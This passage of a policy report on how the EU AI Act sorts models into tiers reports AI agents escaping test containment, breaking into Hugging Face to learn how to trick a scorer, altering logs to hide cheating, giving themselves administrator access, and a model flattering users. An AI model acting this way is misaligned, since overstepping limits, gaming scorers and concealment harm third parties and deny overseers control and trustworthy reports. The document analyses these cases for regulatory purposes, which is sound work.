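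Developers can learn about a model's dangerous abilities before its broad release. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Astra had not yet been broadly released, so OpenAI would have had no reason to restrict those abilities based on a count of public users.

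### Harm from models without users

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined records of the agents' behaviour, and Greenblatt summarised the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

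The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials. OpenAI (2026) found that its models had also got into four accounts on four other services. The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies* reported that the attack affected two more firms.

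Most of the activity came from an internal prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, accounted for about 5 percent of it. Anthropic disclosed a similar case in which a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had already told the US government, and they described the findings as no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had expected.

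The statement mentions no victims, so the discovery is evidence of a dangerous ability but not of damage. But if someone stole the findings or one of the models, anyone who relies on the older cryptography would be at risk, and most of those people would never have used the model.

A rule based only on user numbers would have kept OpenAI's prototype in the lower tier for its whole existence, because the public never had access to it. The models in the cryptography tests would also have been in the lower tier. Neither company would have had an upper-tier duty to contain these models, protect their parameters or report what happened. The rule might have placed Sol in the upper tier, but Sol played a small part in the break-in.

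A compute rule would probably have done better. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* describes the prototype as "comparable in scale" to Sol. If scale means training compute, a threshold low enough to include Sol would also have included the prototype, or come very close.

It is less clear that a capability rule would have helped in time. OpenAI considered the prototype even more capable than Sol, but the break-in happened while the company was still testing the models' hacking ability. OpenAI ran that test with fewer safeguards to see the most the models could do. It could have calculated the prototype's training compute before the test began.

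None of these rules works if the duties start only at release, even when the quantity they depend on is known earlier. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces this late start to laws on ordinary products, which assume that a company finishes developing a product before anyone uses it and that the risks come from use outside the company.

### Whether the AI Act covers unreleased models

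Lawyers disagree about this. The Act leaves research prototypes out of its definition of a general-purpose model, and it also has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development "prior to" a model being placed on the market or put into service. The Next Web concludes that the duty to report serious incidents applies only once a model is on the market, which the prototype never was.

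The Commission's guidelines count some internal uses of a model as placing it on the market. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, this applies when the internal processes are essential for providing a product or service to others, or when they affect people's rights in the EU. A model that filters dangerous requests to a public chatbot could qualify. A prototype used only in hacking tests probably would not, although the Commission could argue that a test that ends in a break-in affects people's rights.

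Pistillo examines several arguments for including internal use and regards the question as open. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies against assuming that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act.

The scope of the exemption could depend on how a court reads the words "prior to". If a company never plans to release a model, all its work on that model might count as prior to release, and the exemption would never end. A court could instead decide that work is "prior to" a release only if the company intends one. On the first reading, OpenAI's statement that it never meant to release the prototype would help its defence, while a company that released a similar model would have had duties from pre-training onwards. That would be strange, since the prototype was at least as dangerous.

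The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent requests for information, as Constantin reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The requests partly covered whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

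Stanciuc reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) that Bloomberg's sources expect formal investigations in December or January. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It also wants to know whether the agents hit any organisations based in the EU.

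Sol may give the Commission an easier case than the prototype does. If Sol was already on the EU market in July, the exemption for work before release no longer applied to it, and the Commission could ask whether OpenAI had properly assessed the risks of testing it. But the Commission would have few people for such work. Stan (2026) put the staff of its evaluation unit at 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

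California's legislators dealt with the problem in SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their own frontier models. The EU could add a similar duty to the AI Act without changing how it sorts models into tiers.

### Acting on impact before it happens

Supporters of tiers based on impact have several ways to make them apply earlier. The simplest is to forecast a model's impact. A provider usually knows how it will distribute a model. If OpenAI plans to put one into ChatGPT, for example, the model will have hundreds of millions of users almost at once.

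Such a forecast doesn't have to be precise. In the spring of 2025, ChatGPT's search function was growing so fast in the EU that one could predict it would soon pass 45 million monthly users.

For products that already have a large audience, forecasts would cover biased answers, bad medical advice and harm to children early enough for the developer to choose better training data. They are much less reliable for a start-up's first product or for an open-weight model. A provider that wants to avoid the upper tier also has a reason to underestimate. The correct forecast for OpenAI's prototype was zero users, so forecasts would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

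A regulator could also rely on the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), a risk can qualify because of "reasonably foreseeable" harm, before anyone is hurt. For example, in late May OpenAI's staff saw models under test reaching the open internet, and a monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the tests continued. By July a break-in somewhere was foreseeable, and OpenAI has since accepted that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

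Foreseeability could therefore cover intrusions, stolen models and attacks on cryptography as well as bias. But to foresee an intrusion, a regulator needs evidence of what the model can do, and a tier based on that evidence is a capability tier. The foreseeability wording would also do little to cover a popular but mediocre model if courts insist that a systemic risk must come from high-impact capabilities, and it can't cover a model that the research exemptions take out of the Act.

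A new model could also be placed in the same tier as the one it replaces. If 50 million people in the EU use a chatbot, the chatbot's next model would be in the upper tier before its training began, as would an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The Stanford proposal's checks on training data could then start before the new model is trained.

Inheriting a tier covers any fault that a new model brings to an existing audience, including bias, false information and bad advice to people in crisis. It doesn't cover research prototypes or a provider's first popular model, which replaces nothing. Extending inheritance to all models in the same family would cover only some of these cases. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test in which an internal model from the same family as Astra gave itself administrator access.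 That model could not have inherited a tier from Astra, which was not yet in wide use and had none.

A grace period is the weakest of these replies. It gives a developer time to comply after its model passes the threshold, but the regulator learns nothing sooner, and delays that are already long get longer. OpenAI's deadline for complying with the Digital Services Act's strictest duties falls about 15 months after it disclosed that ChatGPT's search function was far above the Act's threshold.

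Suppose a chatbot with 60 million users gives one user in 100,000 seriously harmful advice each month. It would harm 600 people a month, or 9,000 in 15 months. Waiting until the impact is known may be acceptable for a mild political slant, which the provider can correct later. Waiting makes no sense for the security of a model's parameters, because a thief who has them can keep using them.

### What early tests miss

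Testing before release can miss harms that appear only when many people use a model. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 100,000, a developer that runs 20,000 test conversations has an 82 percent chance of missing it (0.99999^20,000). After release, the same fault would produce about 500 dangerous answers in 50 million conversations.

A larger test would catch that fault if the developer knew what to look for, but other harms take time to appear. A teenager may come to depend on a chatbot after confiding in it for months, and a developer can't reproduce that in a week of tests. The developer would have to follow real users, or wait for reports from parents and doctors.

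Test results can also be misleading. During the July test, some of OpenAI's agents tried to make their cheating look legitimate and to alter the records of their actions. Greenblatt reports that METR and Redwood saw no successful change to the original transcripts. Still, a regulator that sorts models by test scores would have to check whether each model got its score without cheating.

Kierans and colleagues want auditing to begin at the earliest stages of development. They also cite research that found safety methods from aviation and medicine uncover hazards in AI but remain workable only with continuous monitoring after release. A law that relied on early tests would therefore still need reports of users and incidents, and a way to move a model into the upper tier when those reports revealed a danger the tests had missed.

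## Can the tiers stay valid as the technology changes?

The EU's negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, when GPT-4 was near the frontier. It will also apply to models released in 2027 and later unless the Commission changes it. User counts and lists of sensitive settings also go out of date, but for different reasons and mostly more slowly.

### Compute thresholds

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how fast this is happening. It combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then measures the effect of extra compute by comparing models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same methods. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) added 0.168 points. Frontier models also gained 0.297 points a year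 that extra compute did not explain. To get that gain from compute alone, a developer would have had to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

So the compute needed for a given level of capability fell about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a 2023 model that took 10^25 FLOP would require far less in 2026:

10^25 ÷ 6^3 ≈ 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP

A thousand chips rated at 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 percent of that speed, could train the new model in about 32 hours. The computation used is also less than half of 10^23 FLOP, the usual minimum for a general-purpose model in the Commission's guidelines, so the new model's provider might not have even the basic duties.

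The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, largely because the results differ across Meta's three model families. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found a two- to sixfold gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between two- and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, about sixtyfold, but it relies on Epoch AI's compute figures, so the estimates are not independent. Because annual gains compound, the gap between these estimates grows much wider over three years.

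| Gain per year | Gain over three years | Compute needed in 2026 to match a 10^25 FLOP model from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8-fold | 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 6-fold | 216-fold | 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 10-fold | 1,000-fold | 10^22 FLOP |
| 60-fold | 216,000-fold | 4.6 × 10^19 FLOP |

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt the lower rows. Earlier research put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, but the researchers could account for less than a hundredfold gain in small models. Most of the gain they could explain in large models came from switching to the transformer architecture and better balancing model size with training data. These changes help more as compute grows, so a developer with little compute gets much less than the overall rate of improvement. Both changes also predate 2023, so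 they can't have reduced the compute needed to match a 2023 model since then.

Their experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP, however, and as Epoch AI points out, they extrapolated the results across five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI thinks much of the progress comes from better training data, including text written by other models. It also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores far higher on a well-known benchmark, which implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Even with a twofold yearly gain, a model could match the 2023 model using an eighth of the compute at which the EU sets its threshold.

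Lowering the threshold would leave it even further below the largest training runs, which are growing. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has risen fivefold a year since 2020. To keep the threshold at the same point relative to those runs over three years, the Commission would have to raise it to 10^25 × 5^3, or 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP. That is 27,000 times the figure that would keep it at the same level of capability.

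Whether to raise or lower the threshold depends on what the tier is for. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is an argument for raising the threshold as those models improve. Concern about weapons is a reason to lower it, because a model that can help make one is no safer once a competitor has overtaken it. A much higher threshold would also exclude some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026.

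Leaving the figure unchanged also creates a problem, because models with dangerous abilities could eventually fall below it. Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP today has a dangerous hacking ability. If the compute needed for that ability fell sixfold each year, other developers could reproduce it with less than 10^25 FLOP in about 15 months. If it halved each year, this would take a little over three years.

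*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and that developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Regulation based on compute would probably stop working if a single consumer chip were enough to train such a model. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, it would take about seven years to drop from 10^26 FLOP to what a chip running at 10^14 operations a second can do in a month. Gundlach and colleagues' findings suggest it would take longer.

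A law could lower its threshold by a fixed factor every year, but the rate of progress may itself change. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled AI systems doing a growing share of AI research while the supply of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. Progress kept accelerating by itself in 49 percent of the simulations. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency gains, which a legislature would need to know to set the yearly factor.

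### Capability thresholds

Individual benchmarks can go out of date within months, as the best models approach full marks. An index lasts longer because its makers can add harder tests, but a threshold set at a fixed score soon covers many ordinary models. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. If that continued, a threshold set at the top score in 2026 would be 28 points below the top score in 2028.

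A limit on one dangerous ability should last longer, because it does not depend on how other models perform. Testers would still have to update the limit as defences improve. For example, finding a software flaw is less useful to an attacker once most people have installed the fix.

A regulator could also use an index to decide when to review its rules. In simulations, the method used by Ho and colleagues detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. But it raised false alarms in 38 percent of simulations with no acceleration, so an alarm should start a review and not change anyone's duties by itself.

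### User counts

The Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users is about a tenth of the EU's population, a share that stays meaningful as the technology changes. If the population grew by 5 percent, the Commission could restore the share by raising the number to 47.25 million. More AI services will pass the threshold as AI spreads, as ChatGPT has done, but each will still reach at least about a tenth of the population.

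The AI Act's figure of 10,000 business users is fixed, so it represents a smaller share of the market as more businesses use AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a million EU businesses use general-purpose models now and ten million do so in a few years. If each business used only one model, at most 100 models could reach the figure now, but 1,000 could later. A presumption of high impact that covered 1,000 models would be little use for choosing among them. Legislators could avoid this by setting the figure as a share of the businesses that use AI.

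The word "user" is also becoming less clear. The Joint Research Centre study proposed counting registered users who send more than a minimum number of requests. A bookkeeper who runs 40 AI agents, each with its own account, could be counted 40 times, because an agent can exceed the minimum in seconds. An insurer might use a single API account to assess claims from 300,000 people, and it would count as one customer.

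A regulator could tell hosts to count the people or companies that agents work for, which is feasible because someone pays for each account. If an insurer uses agents to handle claims, the insurer would have to report the number of claimants. As agents take over more work, the number of direct users will become a worse measure of a model's influence, and reports from deployers will matter more.

### Lists of settings and groups

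A list of settings goes out of date mainly because it leaves out new ones. Employers will still be hiring people in ten years, and a rule on hiring tools will apply whatever technology ranks the applicants. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, describes the AI Act's original framework as technology-neutral and context-specific, and sees the compute thresholds that legislators added later as a significant departure.

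But Annex III still leaves out companion chatbots, and the Commission can't add them without new legislation. California and China dealt with them through separate rules, so legislators can respond to a new use even though a list doesn't automatically cover it.

Lists of vulnerable groups are less likely to become outdated when new products appear. A rule that protects minors can cover an AI tutor, a companion app and products that don't exist yet. But a list can still miss people who become vulnerable in new ways, such as adults who come to depend on a chatbot.

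General criteria would probably outlast both kinds of list. For any new use, a regulator could ask how severe the harm might be, whether people could realistically opt out and whether the damage could be undone. Article 7 already sets out these criteria for high-risk systems. Two groups that advise the Commission, its Chief Scientific Advisors and the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, took a similar approach in a joint statement on 16 November 2026. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they recommend stronger testing and human oversight for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse, and would let lower-risk uses advance faster. They also want regulation to change as the technology does, but their summary proposes no new threshold.

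Criteria are harder for companies to apply than lists. A company can check whether the law lists its product, but it can't be sure how an official will judge reversibility.

### The EU's attempt to update its threshold

The Commission can change the compute threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany were pressing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision and a rebuttal mechanism. Providers can already contest their classification, so the experts presumably wanted a clearer or easier way to do it. The Commission planned to brief member states in September and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of digital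 law.

The Commission's Omnibus proposal of November 2025 did not raise the compute threshold. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called the threshold "outdated" and complained that the Commission had missed a chance to raise it (Euronews, 2025).

The internal note of February 2026 kept the review of the compute threshold on the priority list but gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It was unclear whether the Commission could still adopt the criteria in 2026. These priorities favour compute, because the Commission could change the automatic threshold without clarifying how much reach counts towards a designation.

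In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months and that the Commission had still not committed to updating it.

The Commission does not appear to have adopted a new figure by early December 2026. Its scientific panel met on 23 November. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists discussions on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. It does not mention the threshold or the classification of models. The panel could still take up the question, since the AI Office invited its members to suggest topics.

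Raising the threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would help only for a while. Epoch AI projects that about as many models will exceed 10^26 at the start of 2027 as exceeded 10^25 in mid-2025. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will rise tenfold in about 17 months. To include most of the Claude models released in 2026 in the tier, the Commission would also have to designate them one at a time. The French and German request therefore makes sense only if a capability test accompanies the higher threshold.

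### The California approach

Besides whether a measure fits the rule's purpose, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* considers three practical properties. The first is determination time, or when the measure can be known, which is much earlier for compute than for impact. The second is measurability, because companies and officials who disagree about how to count something may spend years arguing about the method. The third is external verifiability, or whether anyone outside the company can check the result. The report cites an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that a rule may achieve little if companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

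No measure does well on all of these, and they also age differently.

| Measure | First known | Ease of measurement | Outside checks | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Fairly standard methods | Possible through whoever runs the chips | Quickly |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | After training | Little agreement on which tests to trust | Possible with access to the model | Slowly, if testers keep them current |
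| Reach | After release | Easy for one service, hard across many products | Depends on reports from hosts | Slowly as a share, quickly as a fixed count |
| Context of use | Partly before release, from marketing | Needs data from deployers | Partly possible, from registers and advertisements | Misses new uses |

The report concludes that legislators should not rely on compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as an easy first filter. It describes risk tests and observed impact as promising for safety policy but not yet practical enough. Its most useful advice on keeping tiers valid is that laws should allow a measure to be replaced, as well as its value changed. If a law allows only the FLOP threshold to be updated, it will still depend on compute after compute has stopped being informative.

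Article 51 of the AI Act lets the Commission use delegated acts to amend the threshold and supplement benchmarks and indicators. But delegated acts can change only non-essential elements of a law, as LexisNexis notes, so the Commission would probably need new legislation to make a model's reach an automatic trigger.

Staff at the Institute for Law & AI commented on a draft of the California report. *LawAI’s Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a law state the purpose of its definitions, require periodic reviews and name a body with enough information and expertise to update the definitions.

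SB 53 follows much of this advice. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The law gives each definition a purpose, such as ensuring that "frontier model" covers models at the frontier of AI development. The department must consider federal and international standards and the views of academics, companies and the open-source community. It must also consider how early a developer can know whether it is covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify it. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026.

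Those last considerations all favour compute over reach, but none concerns how well a definition predicts harm. The department cannot change the definitions, so an outdated threshold stays in force until the legislature changes it. The Claude models that advanced the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP are an obvious case for the first review to examine, because none of them is a "frontier model" under the present definition.

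### A combined procedure

These recommendations could be combined into a single procedure. The version below uses the EU's existing figures where there are any, and its other figures are illustrative.

1. Before training, the developer estimates the model's compute. If it will exceed 10^25 FLOP, the developer notifies the regulator, secures the model's parameters and agrees on a plan for testing.
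2. Before release or extensive internal use, the developer runs tests that the regulator has chosen, and an independent body checks the results. The model enters the upper tier if it exceeds the limit for any dangerous ability. If it exceeds none, the developer's extra duties end.
3. After release, hosts report users and deployers report the people their systems affect. A provider whose model reaches 45 million people in the EU has to test it for bias and false information. If the model affects 100,000 people a year in a sensitive setting, the provider has to test for the harms typical of that setting. These duties apply whatever the model's training compute.
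4. A model can move down. Duties based on reach end after a full year below the threshold, as they do under the Digital Services Act. Duties based on capability end if better tests show that the model lacks the ability or that new defences have made it harmless, but not because a competitor has released a stronger model.
5. Every year the regulator reviews the figures, the tests and the list of settings, and recommends replacing any measure that no longer works.

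Under this procedure, the developer of a frontier model with dangerous hacking ability would have duties before training began, and stricter ones after the tests. The provider of a weak chatbot trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have no extra duties until the chatbot became popular or many children used it. The provider would then have to deal with bias and harm to children, but would not have to pay for biological weapons tests. The provider of a model used in hiring tools would gain duties because the model affects job applicants, even if only 2,000 recruiters used it.

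This process would still miss a small biology model, because it would use too little compute for the filter and have too few users for the later steps. The regulator would need another filter for such models, perhaps based on the type of training data.

The yearly review would also need evidence of harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. Reporting would start with a short, precise list of harms, which would expand as reports revealed new ones. If parents repeatedly reported the same problem with a new kind of product, the regulator could add that setting to its list without waiting for a count of users.

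### What combining measures would cost

The procedure is more complicated than a single threshold. A provider would have to track its compute, its test results, its users and the settings in which people use its model, and its duties could change several times in two years. Most developers would avoid this, since few train models above 10^25 FLOP or reach 45 million people. Most of the work would fall to hosts and deployers, including small firms that now report nothing. A minimum size for reporting would help these firms but make the count less complete.

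Companies would also have less certainty. At present a provider can usually predict its tier from its training plans. Under the combined procedure it could predict only that it would have to run tests, and the results might force it to delay or restrict a release. Bertuzzi describes the EU's threshold as an early test of how well adaptable rules fit with predictable ones. A regulator could give a year's notice of any change and apply it only to training runs that start afterwards. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, a new compute figure would be out of date by that factor before it took effect. Long notice therefore suits user thresholds and reporting rules better than limits on dangerous abilities.

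Staffing may be the hardest problem. Suppose that checking one model's tests takes three people two months. The 36 people Stan counted in the Commission's evaluation unit could then check 72 models a year if they did nothing else. Comparing the Centre for the Governance of AI's forecast for the end of 2028 with Epoch AI's count from mid-2025 implies roughly 20 to 80 new models above 10^25 FLOP a year. The unit could check 20 models a year but not 80, and lowering the filter to keep up with efficiency gains would add many more.

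Regulators also need staff to handle incident reports. The California report cites an estimate that receiving and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the US government billions of dollars over ten years, though the expected benefits are far greater. Counting users is much cheaper for a regulator because hosts do most of the counting.

Outside laboratories could run some of the tests, if the regulator had enough experts to judge the results. The regulator could also test one model in each family and assume that later versions behave similarly. That would save much time, but it would have missed the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.
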